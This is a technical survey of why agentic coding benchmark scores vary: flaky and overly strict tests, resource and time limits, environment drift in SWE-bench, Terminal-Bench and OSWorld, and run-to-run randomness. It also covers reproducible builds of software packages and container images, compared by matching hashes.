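Other researchers have kept the patches fixed and changed the tests, which measures the quality of the tests rather than their repeatability. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so they also ran all the projects' other tests. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the human fix did not.

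Wang and colleagues ran each failing test 20 times with the reference patch and discarded any with mixed results, to avoid blaming patches for flaky tests. This check would miss a test that is flaky only with the agent's patch, as in the Python sets example. It would also miss many tests that fail rarely, since 20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A few of the 68 patches may therefore have been correct.

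*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* retested 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all for tasks whose tests two language models had judged too strict. A language model loosened the tests so that they no longer required details missing from the task description, and 1,331 of the patches (61%) then passed. The researchers also reran the original tests and did not count any patch that now passed them, so flaky failures should not have inflated the figure.

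Looser tests accept wrong patches as well as correct ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed, and most of those they inspected missed part of the problem. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that the strict tests wrongly rejected.

Counting both passes and failures makes these results comparable with the instability in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. The 68 broken patches account for 4.5% of the three agents' 1,500 verdicts, and the 1,331 patches that passed the looser tests account for 9% of the 15,000 verdicts behind the top 30 submissions. In the archive, 0.1% of verdicts varied between reruns. Unless the archive is very unusual, unsuitable tests cause far more wrong verdicts on SWE-bench Verified than flaky tests do.

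### Why the flakiness figures differ

The figures for unstable verdicts range from zero to 11.3%.

| Replayed work | What the researchers counted | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Problems | 34 of 300 | 11.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Go follow-up | Accepted patches | 2 of 146 | 1.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tasks | 1 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Evaluations | 2 of 1,929 | 0.1% |
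| SWE-Bench Pro, other languages | Accepted patches | 0 of 222 | 0% |

Both SWE-Bench Pro figures look better than they would for all patches, because the researchers included only patches that had already passed three runs. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks that involve images, also found no instability in a smaller check. Each of 20 fixed patches was evaluated five times and got the same verdict every time, which is compatible with up to 14% of such patches being unstable. Stable verdicts can also be useless, as on one of the ten tasks, where the grader could not distinguish the developers' fix from the unrepaired code.

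Part of the gap between SWE-bench Lite and the Darwin Gödel Machine comes from counting flaky problems rather than flaky patches. A problem counts as flaky if any of its patches passes on some runs and fails on others, so testing more patches makes more problems count as flaky. If each patch had an independent 0.1% chance of being unstable, 22% of problems with 250 patches would have at least one unstable patch. The Darwin Gödel Machine replay had only about ten patches per task.

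That cannot be the main explanation, because 30 of the 34 flaky problems in SWE-bench Lite were flaky with the reference patch alone. Those 30 make up 10% of the problems, which is still 20 times the share of unstable tasks in the archive. The choice of projects probably doesn't explain the difference either. Most of the flaky problems came from Django, but so did 1,399 of the 1,929 replayed evaluations, and none of these was unstable on the first machine.

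The environments differed more. In 2024, Brown and colleagues used images in which some package versions were apparently not pinned. Ding and colleagues used stored images from September 2025 and identified each one exactly, so every run started from the same files. They also switched off the network. A test that depends on an outside website may pass on some runs and fail on others with the network on, but it fails every time with the network off. It would then appear in the replay as a stable disagreement with the archive, as happened with the two Sphinx tasks.

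The benchmarks also differ, since engineers had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The number of runs may differ too. Brown and colleagues don't say how many they used to find the flaky problems, but if they used more than the three in the archive replay, they would have found more of them.

The machine can matter as much as any of these factors. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce 137 tests that an earlier large study had labelled flaky. On new hardware, only 62 (45%) gave mixed results, even though some runs deliberately put the machine under stress. Of the other 75, 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs. If flaky problems in SWE-bench Lite behave similarly, about half of the 34 might look stable on another machine. The rate of flaky problems would still be more than ten times the archive's, so the images, the network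 and the number of runs probably account for much of the remaining difference. Rerunning the 34 problems in the current images, with and without a network, would show how much each contributes.

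## How machines, dates and outside services change benchmark results

The replays in the previous section kept the agent's work fixed and varied only the grading. In a full benchmark run, the agent also installs packages, writes code and runs tests before grading, so a memory limit or a missing package can change its work as well as the grader's verdict. Studies of scores from full runs measure both effects together and show larger differences than the replays did.

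### Resource limits on Terminal-Bench

In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands in a container to complete tasks such as compiling an old program or fitting a statistical model. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, has 89 tasks, each with recommended processor capacity and memory. When Anthropic ran it, the scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, written by Gian Segato in February 2026, attributes the difference in scores to how strictly each system enforced the recommendations.

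A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so exceeding it even briefly ended the attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six settings, from strict limits to no limits. It used the same Claude model, tasks and harness (the program that gives a model its tools) each time. The table shows three of the settings.

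| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The 2-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40), but the 6-point difference probably isn't (p < 0.01). Tripling the limit prevented many crashes without raising the score much, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

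Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. According to Anthropic, the extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one task involving a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some AI models begin by installing several large Python packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit can therefore favour one model over another, even if the tests are stable for both.

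Regrading on a larger machine would not recover these lost successes, because the agent never produced a solution to grade. In the earlier experiments on processor and memory limits, by contrast, the code stayed the same and only the test results changed.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no significance test for this figure, although scores rose with each increase in memory.

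Time limits can matter more than memory. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, gave agents up to 32 times the usual time on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench. Under the normal limit, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time, and GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than with Terminal-Bench's standard one. The longer limit closed most of that gap, so the standard harness had scored lower mainly because it was slower. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

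Because the limit is on elapsed time, slow responses from a model's servers also use it up. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect.

### Running the same agent ten times

An agent's score also varies between runs with the same settings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran with two harnesses and at two temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). Each of the 12 combinations ran ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

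The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with one harness. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. Qwen3-32B's scores at this setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with one harness, because small rounding differences in the model's arithmetic can change which token is most likely. Each token influences the ones after it, so a small difference can grow. In one Django task, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

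Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one harness, so it would have been a poor way to make runs identical even if it had worked.

Each run produces a new patch, so this variation is different from instability in regrading the same patch. With its other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on 37% of tasks. When Ding and colleagues graded the same patch three times in the Darwin Gödel Machine replay, only 0.1% of evaluations gave mixed results.

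If 0.1% of verdicts on 500 tasks were coin flips, this unstable grading would give the score a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. At 11.3%, the share of SWE-bench Lite problems that Brown and colleagues found flaky, the standard deviation would be 0.75 points, half the observed 1.5. Unstable grading would then explain only a quarter of the variance in scores, so most of the variation must come from differences in the agents' work.

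Repeated runs make it possible to detect smaller improvements. A standard formula gives the number of runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, averages four runs per benchmark. At that standard deviation, four runs would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points.

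If a strict memory limit kills an agent's containers, ten runs give a precise estimate only of the score under that limit. The same agent may score several points higher on another machine. Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several days and being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the agents ran in the same documented set-up.

### Defects and drift in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated checks and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues then audited all 89 tasks with the help of AI agents. The agents examined the files, earlier attempts and user reports, ran the reference solutions and proposed repairs. The maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

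They found defects in 28 tasks, some of which had more than one:

| Defect | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagreed | 16 |
| Something outside the task had changed since release | 12 |
| The environment or its resource limits were unsuitable | 8 |

The second row is environment drift, which affected 43% of the defective tasks and 13% of the whole benchmark, even though the benchmark used pinned container images. Terminal-Bench (2026) explained when it released the repaired version 2.1 in May that the images fixed the preinstalled software, but tasks with internet access could still depend on outside packages and services. The release note counts nine drifted tasks instead of 12.

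Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness gaining the most. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower, probably because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them anyway.

Drift contributed little to the higher scores. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates, and in all five the instructions had conflicted with the tests. One task required a file that works as both a Python and a C program. Its tests rejected solutions that left a compiled copy in the same folder, although the instructions allowed this. After the repair, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%.

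Drift was the only defect in eight tasks. Their average pass rate fell by about 5 points after the maintainers repaired them. In five of the eight, the maintainers changed only the reference solution, so in most of these the agents faced the same task as before, and any difference in their pass rates was probably chance. A reference solution is a fixed script that fails if a package it needs disappears, but an agent can look for another version.

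Of the five, overfull-hbox was the exception. Its pass rate fell the most, from 53% to 37%, because drift had caused false acceptances. A broken build had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, and it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects.

The agents' ranking hardly changed between the versions. No agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This supports broad comparisons, but comparisons between agents with similar scores are less reliable. Also, 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions, which would keep the rankings similar even if the repairs had large effects.

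The audit could also have missed some drift. Its cheaper AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on running the reference solutions. They report that every drift defect broke the reference solution, but this method would mostly find defects that break it. It could miss a change that breaks only other correct solutions, like the missing Go packages in the earlier replay.

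Some environment faults appear only with a particular harness. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier repair in which Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, adapted all 89 images to Claude Code. One change installed a standard set of system tools, without which the agent crashed. Z.ai reports that the environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

### Packages, download limits and the host machine

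Poolside independently repaired dependency drift in nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Only four are among the 12 that Buchanan and colleagues classed as drifted, and three are not among the 28 defective tasks at all. Together, the two lists contain 17 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark. The teams may have run the tasks on different dates and machines, or used different definitions of drift. One team's list of drifted tasks may omit some that another team needs to repair.

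Running many tasks at once can also make a correct solution fail. Package registries limit how often a user can download files, and hundreds of containers requesting packages at the same time can exceed that limit. Poolside kept its own copies of the outside files for seven Terminal-Bench tasks and made other steps retry when a service failed.

Outside services also affected results on SWE-bench Verified. Eight tasks from Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, contact a public test website that sometimes returns errors under heavy load. Poolside redirected this traffic to a local copy of the site. A Sphinx task failed because a page at w3.org now refuses access, so Poolside changed the task to allow for the refusal.

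A container image can't remove every difference between machines, because a container shares the host machine's kernel, the central part of its operating system. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark covering other programming languages, failed every time in Poolside's system. The task's test expected an error when a connection closed during set-up, but the kernel returned success. The same image could have passed on a machine with a different kernel. Poolside changed the test to accept both results.

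Such repairs make grading more reliable but can leave each developer with its own version of the benchmark. Poolside also replaced Terminal-Bench's separate resource limits for each task with 32 processor cores, 48 gigabytes of memory and three hours for every task. It then compared its models' scores with those other developers had published. Given the 6-point effect in Anthropic's experiment, differences of a few points in that comparison could come from the machines.

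### Tasks that depend on live websites

Websites can change more abruptly than packages, and old versions are often unavailable. OSWorld is a benchmark in which an agent operates a virtual computer with ordinary programs, including a web browser. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, which could lower an agent's score on that section by as much as 28 points.

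OSWorld's developers had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024. Fifteen months later, they had collected about 300 problems, which took a team of ten roughly two months to fix. Not all of these involved websites, but XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes several ways in which outside changes had broken tasks:

- Shopping and search sites began to block automated visitors or ask them to prove they were human.
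- An internet speed-testing site removed the export button that one task required.
- Booking tasks stopped working as their dates passed or venues became unavailable.
- Google Drive, which stored the benchmark's own files, blocked downloads when too many people requested them.

Some graders failed even when the agent could still do the task, because they looked for an item at an exact position in a page's code. The developers rewrote many of these checks to use the page's URL instead. They also replaced some websites with similar ones, extended the booking periods and marked tasks that were likely to change again.

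The benchmark was still unstable after these repairs. Epoch AI later found that about 10% of the tasks still relied on live web data, and that the developers had changed another 10% or so of the instructions since the July 2025 update. Repairs also make scores harder to compare over time, because an agent can score higher on a repaired benchmark without having improved.

The best score on OSWorld-Verified rose from about 61% at the benchmark's release to 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. Better agents probably account for most of that rise, but the exact share is uncertain because the tasks and websites also changed. In June 2026, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page announced a successor, OSWorld 2.0. Its 108 tasks are much longer, taking a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

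A more lasting remedy is to replace live websites with local copies. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's whole environment when it is released. *WebAnything* (2026) builds local websites with fixed starting data that can be restored before each task, so one agent's purchases or edits don't affect the next. Frozen sites are less realistic, however, because they never test whether an agent can cope with a redesigned page or an unexpected request to prove it is human.

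XLANG Lab also tried to reduce differences between machines by offering a shared testing platform on Amazon's cloud service. An agent must run there under the lab's supervision to appear on the verified leaderboard. The lab had found that when people ran the benchmark separately, some changed tasks to get higher scores and few reported the errors they discovered.

### Choosing resource limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmark builders give each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition and prevented almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Scores at the two levels still differed by almost 2 points, which could be due to chance but is enough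 to reorder agents with similar scores.

For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised limits that had been too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. This ensures that at least one correct solution can finish. But an agent may need far more time and memory than the reference solution, because it doesn't start with the answer and has to explore and make mistakes.

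For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, chose limits that did not affect the final results, and gave every task eight hours. The leading models now rarely run out of time, but limits chosen this way still depend on the models used to set them. Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens across the benchmark as Claude Opus 5, sometimes reached the eight-hour limit.

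### Version numbers that tell users what to repeat

Changing a benchmark raises the question of which old results remain valid. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's three-part version number has provided an answer:

| Part that increases | What to do with old results | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Run the agents again | New tasks, different instructions or resource limits |
| Second | Grade the finished work again | Repaired tests, closed loopholes |
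| Third | Keep the old scores | Documentation, newly pinned packages, repairs to flaky reference solutions |

In the chat-server example, giving the agent's container more memory would require a new run, because the agent might write a different patch. Replacing the test's two-second wait with repeated attempts to connect would only require regrading. Pinning the networking library would leave the old scores in place.

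The third rule is safe only if the maintainers pinned the package before a new release changed any results. If a release had already caused correct patches to fail, the old scores would still include those false rejections, and the maintainers would need to regrade any work submitted after that release.

Regrading also requires someone to have kept the agent's finished work. For SWE-bench, the work is a small patch, but a Terminal-Bench grader examines the container the agent leaves behind, so an operator may need to store much more.

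Under these rules, version 2.1 should have had a new first number, since it changed instructions and resource limits. It is now archived with a best score of 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page. Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks, and the best agent at release solved about 34% of them. Snorkel AI reports a best score of 71.2% on the current version, 4.1. Newer models probably explain much of this increase, but version 4.0 also repaired 19 tasks, removed eight and changed the time limits. Two of the removed tasks had become so easy that every current model solved them in all five attempts.

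### Leaving out unreliable tasks

Leaving out a task is quicker than repairing it. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating, and others require packages that are incompatible with the project's old code.

Excluding these 16 tasks probably has little effect on the score. Epoch AI calculated that removing them would change GPT-5 Mini's result on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for an agent that solves all the other tasks and none of these. Such a result is unlikely, because agents on the other leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

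However, developers have excluded different numbers of tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so their percentages came from slightly different sets of tasks. Anthropic later repaired the faulty tasks and returned to all 500.

Builders can also screen out faulty tasks before release. *Update from Hell* (2026) extends the usual check with a reference patch and an empty patch for DepBench, a benchmark in which an agent repairs a project after one of its packages has been upgraded. Each task must meet four conditions in the same round of checks:

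1. The original project works.
2. The new tests fail after the upgrade if nobody has repaired the code.
3. They pass after both the upgrade and the reference repair.
4. They fail if someone applies the repair without the upgrade.

The last condition confirms that the task depends on the upgrade. The builders kept 203 of 4,660 candidate changes (4.4%), though other requirements may also have excluded some candidates. Poolside used the simpler check on its training data, along with filters for popularity and code quality, and kept between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 code changes.

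One successful round doesn't rule out flaky tests, and even many rounds would miss cases like those in SWE-bench Lite where only the model's patches were flaky. Buchanan and colleagues applied their audit to another collection and missed a task with nondeterministic grading, which human reviewers then found. They suggest that repeated runs could help catch such cases.

A benchmark task that passes its checks at release can still break later when its environment changes, so maintainers need to repeat the checks. Terminal-Bench has added automated audits to its review process, including a command that rebuilds a task and runs its reference solution.

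Screening also changes what a benchmark measures. Tests that involve networks, timing or several processes are more likely to be flaky, so removing unreliable tasks leaves a larger share of small, self-contained ones. An agent that does well on those may still struggle with the server software where many flaky failures occur. Repairing unreliable tasks instead of removing them avoids some of this bias. The 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1 included many of the benchmark's harder problems. Nineteen were classed as hard, and agents solved the full set of 28 only 48% of the time on average, even after the repairs.

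## Experiments that rebuild software and compare the files

Many of the repairs in the previous section pinned packages or stored local copies of outside files so that every run would start with the same software. But building the same source code with the same tools doesn't always produce the same program. Rebuild experiments measure how often it does by building software twice and comparing the resulting files.

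The comparison uses a hash, a short value computed from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte gives an unrelated one. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes this check, explains that anyone can inspect the source code of free software, but almost everyone installs a copy that someone else compiled. If several independent builders get the same hash from the same source, an attacker can't secretly alter one builder's copy.

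*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes this strict standard from two weaker ones. A rebuilt environment is functionally equivalent to the original if it contains the same components in the same versions. Software is rebuildable if the build still finishes, whatever it produces.

### Two hashes for the same content

Suppose the chat server's build writes a settings file containing the line "port=8000" and packs it into an archive. Common archive formats store the time each file was last changed, and tar stores it as the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

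1. At 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the build creates the file and the archive. The stored time is 1796119200.
2. An hour later, a second build creates the same file again. The stored time is now 1796122800.
3. Both archives unpack to the same line of text, but the stored times differ, so the hashes differ too.
4. An engineer sets a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to the time of the last change to the source code, 1796083200, and makes the build store that time instead of the current one.
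5. The next two archives are identical and have the same hash, provided nothing else in them varies.

The variable is a convention, so it has no effect on a tool that ignores it.

Solarin (2026) reports in *It's Not Just Timestamps* that two builds of a small Python web application produced container images with different hashes, one beginning with 44c6fb81 and the other with e391a774. Solarin then revised the recipe to pin the base image by its hash, pin the web framework Flask to version 3.0.0, leave out a second package and set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Two builds from the revised recipe both gave a hash beginning with 50d70b92. However, Flask installs several other packages that the recipe doesn't pin, so a rebuild a year later could still differ.

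### Why two builds differ

Timestamps are only one of several common causes:

- The compiler may record the folder in which it ran. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a Microsoft framework called CCF and could match the published hash only by using Microsoft's folder, "/_w/CCF".
- File systems can list a folder's contents in different orders, and many builds process files in the order they receive them.
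- A tool may generate random values. Reproducible Builds describes how GNOME Clocks, a desktop clock program, stopped being reproducible because its sound files contained varying serial numbers. A developer fixed this by switching to another audio encoder.
- Build steps that run in parallel may write to a shared file in whatever order they finish.
- The output may include details of the host machine, such as its operating system version or number of processor cores. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, found both in software built with Nix, a package manager.

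Some builds also include secrets that an outsider can't reproduce. Wilde and colleagues found two programs that generated a new security certificate during every build, and a third whose published version contained a signature made with a private key.

Two tools from the Reproducible Builds project help find these causes. Diffoscope unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ. Disorderfs is a file system that deliberately behaves unpredictably, for example by shuffling the order of files, to expose builds that depend on such details.

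Diagnosing why a rebuild differs is still difficult. Malka and colleagues ran diffoscope on about 86,000 Nix packages that had not rebuilt identically and searched the differences for four common causes. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages, but all four causes together explained only 19.7%.

### How a hermetic build works

A hermetic build can use only its declared inputs, which prevents differences in the host's installed software from changing the result.

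Bazel, a build tool from Google, divides a build into steps. Each step declares the files it reads and writes, and Bazel can run it in a sandbox that hides other project files and can block the network. Developers can specify the expected hash of a file downloaded from the internet, and Bazel rejects the file if its hash doesn't match. Bazel also hashes each step's inputs and command, and reuses an earlier result if neither has changed. By default, a step may still use a compiler installed on the host, so a fully hermetic build, which doesn't depend on the host's software, must declare the compiler as an input too.

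Nix treats a package as a function that turns inputs into files. Its recipe for htop, a program that monitors running processes, lists the version, the hash of the source code and the other packages the build needs. Nix fetches the source, checks its hash and builds the program in a sandbox without network access. It stores the result in a folder whose name contains a hash of all the inputs. Changing any input changes the folder name, so several versions can exist side by side.

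That address identifies only the inputs, so two Nix builds can produce different files with the same address. In June 2020, only 6% of Nix's Python packages rebuilt identically, although Nix had declared their inputs and built them in a sandbox. Malka and colleagues traced the problem to an update of pip, Python's package installer, that changed how pip compiled Python files. By April 2023, 98% rebuilt identically.

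A reproducible build can also contain a bug. Before the agent's patch, the chat server crashed if its settings file didn't specify a port. If that code built reproducibly, everyone who built it would get an identical program with the same bug.

### Rebuilding Debian, Nix and Android apps

The Linux distribution Debian tests its packages continuously, and one system builds each package twice, varying conditions such as the clock and the host name. An undated status page from Reproducible Builds covers 37,469 packages in Debian's testing version for ordinary PC processors. Of these, 95.2% produced identical files, 3.4% produced different ones and 1.0% failed to build.

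A second system tries to reproduce the packages that Debian has published, using files that record the original build environment, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. By May 2026, it had reproduced about 98.3% of the packages that run on any processor type, according to Sibaud (2026) in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*. The higher rate probably reflects both this narrower set of packages and the attempt to copy the original conditions instead of varying them.

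That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that reproducibility had become a requirement. Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the testing version if they can't be reproduced, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. As worded, the rule doesn't block updates to packages that were already unreproducible. Exceptions are possible, according to a project report reposted on longform.social.

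Malka and colleagues rebuilt 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection, dated July 2017 to April 2023, and compared 709,816 package builds with the files Nix's servers originally published. Apart from a drop in 2020, between 69% and 91% of packages in each snapshot matched, and the share rose over time. In the April 2023 snapshot, more than 98% of Perl packages matched, but only about 60% of Haskell packages did.

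More than 99.6% of the Nix packages at least built again without errors. But the researchers took each package's source code and dependencies from Nix's archive, so the experiment doesn't show how many would build without it.

Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, had found reproducible when it published them. According to a summary by Reproducible Builds, 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% of the whole set was still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures. Long-term reproducibility therefore needs an archive of inputs as well as a deterministic build.

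### Rebuilding container images and Python packages

Container images, which most graders use, are rarely identical when rebuilt. Solarin looked for build recipes in 2,000 GitHub projects and found a working one in 1,123. Building from the same recipe twice gave identical images in only 30 cases (2.7%). Replacing the timestamps with the time of the last code change made the images identical in another 209 (18.6%). Of the remaining mismatches that Solarin analysed, 43% contained different system logs and 37% different caches or databases.

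Both builds in each pair ran on the same type of machine in the same testing service. Images built months apart on different machines would probably match less often. A grader that needs the same environment again should therefore keep the image, identified by its hash, instead of rebuilding it from the recipe.

*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,449 releases of popular Python packages that contained no compiled components. It used two automated tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, to find each release's source code and rebuild it. Macaron rebuilt 68.0% of the releases, but only 15.4% of those rebuilds were identical to the published files. Oss-rebuild rebuilt 56.5%, of which only 19.1% were identical.

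The right source is sometimes hard to find. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a library for testing code that uses dates, macaron chose the commit that started the release process. The developers changed the version number in the next commit, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead.

Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that Python's main package registry has no defined procedure for reproducible builds. Cannon argues that recording which software was used in a build would help even without a matching hash, because users could check whether the build had used a tool that later turned out to be compromised.

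### Software that depends on matching hashes

Some services rely on reproducible builds for their security. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that keeps a program's data hidden even from the machine's operator. The processor reports a hash of the program running there, which lets a user check the program remotely. But the user can connect that hash to source code only by building the source and getting the same hash.

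Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments of this kind. For 88 of them, the developers had not published the source code or had not published a hash or program to compare with the rebuild. The researchers matched seven of the remaining 27 using public information and another three with help from the developers. The other 105 (91%) were not reproducible.

Missing information caused many of the failures. The documentation for Gramine, a system for running ordinary programs in protected memory, named Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform. But the published hash came from a build on Debian 11, and the researchers could match it only after the developers supplied the exact dependencies and compiler settings.

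Among the 84 non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Bazel, Nix or a similar tool were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system was unspecified. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but teams that choose such tools may already care more about reproducibility. Ten of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed did not prioritise or consider reproducibility.

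The table compares all these results on a common basis, counting software that failed to build as a mismatch.

| Software | What the rebuild had to match | Attempts | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian testing version | A second test build | 37,469 | 95.2% |
| Nix, April 2023 | Published files | Over 70,000 | About 91% |
| F-Droid apps, previously reproducible | Published files | 18,904 | 78% |
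| Container images, timestamps fixed where needed | A second test build | 2,000 | 12% |
| Python packages, using oss-rebuild | Published files | 10,449 | 10.8% |
| Trusted-execution software | A published hash or program | 115 | 8.7% |

Debian and Nix have central teams that control build tools and can repair thousands of packages at once, while people who write Dockerfiles and Python packages mostly choose their own tools. Regular monitoring may also help. Volunteers check the packages in Nix's small installation image for reproducibility, and more than 95% have matched since May 2019. But reproducibility can also improve by accident. Malka and colleagues examined 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, and in 93 of them the developers had not mentioned reproducibility.

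### Removing harmless differences before comparing

When a rebuild can't produce an identical file, a tool can canonicalize both files before comparing them. Canonicalization converts the files to a standard form by removing differences that don't affect how the software works, for example by giving every file in an archive the same timestamp and sorting the files by name. It can be applied to old releases, even though their original builds can't be changed.

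In *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) tested canonicalization on 12,283 Java files that had not rebuilt identically. Google's oss-rebuild made 9.5% of the pairs of original and rebuilt files match, and the researchers' own tool, Chains-Rebuild, raised this to 26.9%. These figures are not a reproducibility rate for Java, because the researchers deliberately collected files that differed. Another tool, jNorm, which standardises compiled Java code, resolved 267 of 898 such differences.

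Dietrich and colleagues built a similar tool for Python, daleq4py. A Python package includes a file naming the program that built it, such as "setuptools (75.6.0)". A rebuild with a newer setuptools changes that line, which also changes the package's list of hashes for its other files. Daleq4py ignores the name if it belongs to a trusted build tool, discards the list and calculates its own hashes. It also ignores comments and formatting in Python code.

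With these rules, daleq4py found the rebuilt package equivalent to the published one in 3,588 cases for macaron and 4,374 for oss-rebuild, three to four times the number of identical files. daleq4py counted only packages whose Python source files already matched the published versions apart from comments and formatting.

A mismatch is stronger evidence of tampering when there are fewer false alarms. Suppose attackers have tampered with one release in 10,000 and every altered release produces a mismatch. About 81% of the oss-rebuild packages differed from the published files, so a mismatch would raise the chance of tampering only to about 1 in 8,100. Daleq4py reduces mismatches to 26% of the rebuilt packages, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 2,600, still too low to treat most mismatches as attacks.

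Sharma and colleagues warn that careless canonicalization can remove meaningful differences and make altered software appear to match. Dietrich and colleagues reply that their rules remove only information that can't affect a package's behaviour, but they based this claim on a review of the rules, not a machine-checked proof.

Daleq4py's rule of ignoring comments, for example, could miss an attack. A Python program can read its own source file while running, so comments can affect its behaviour. An attacker could publish code that executes instructions hidden in a comment, then add the harmful comment only to the released package. Daleq4py would discard the comment and treat the two versions as equivalent. The attack would be conspicuous, however, because the code that reads the comment would have to appear in the public source.

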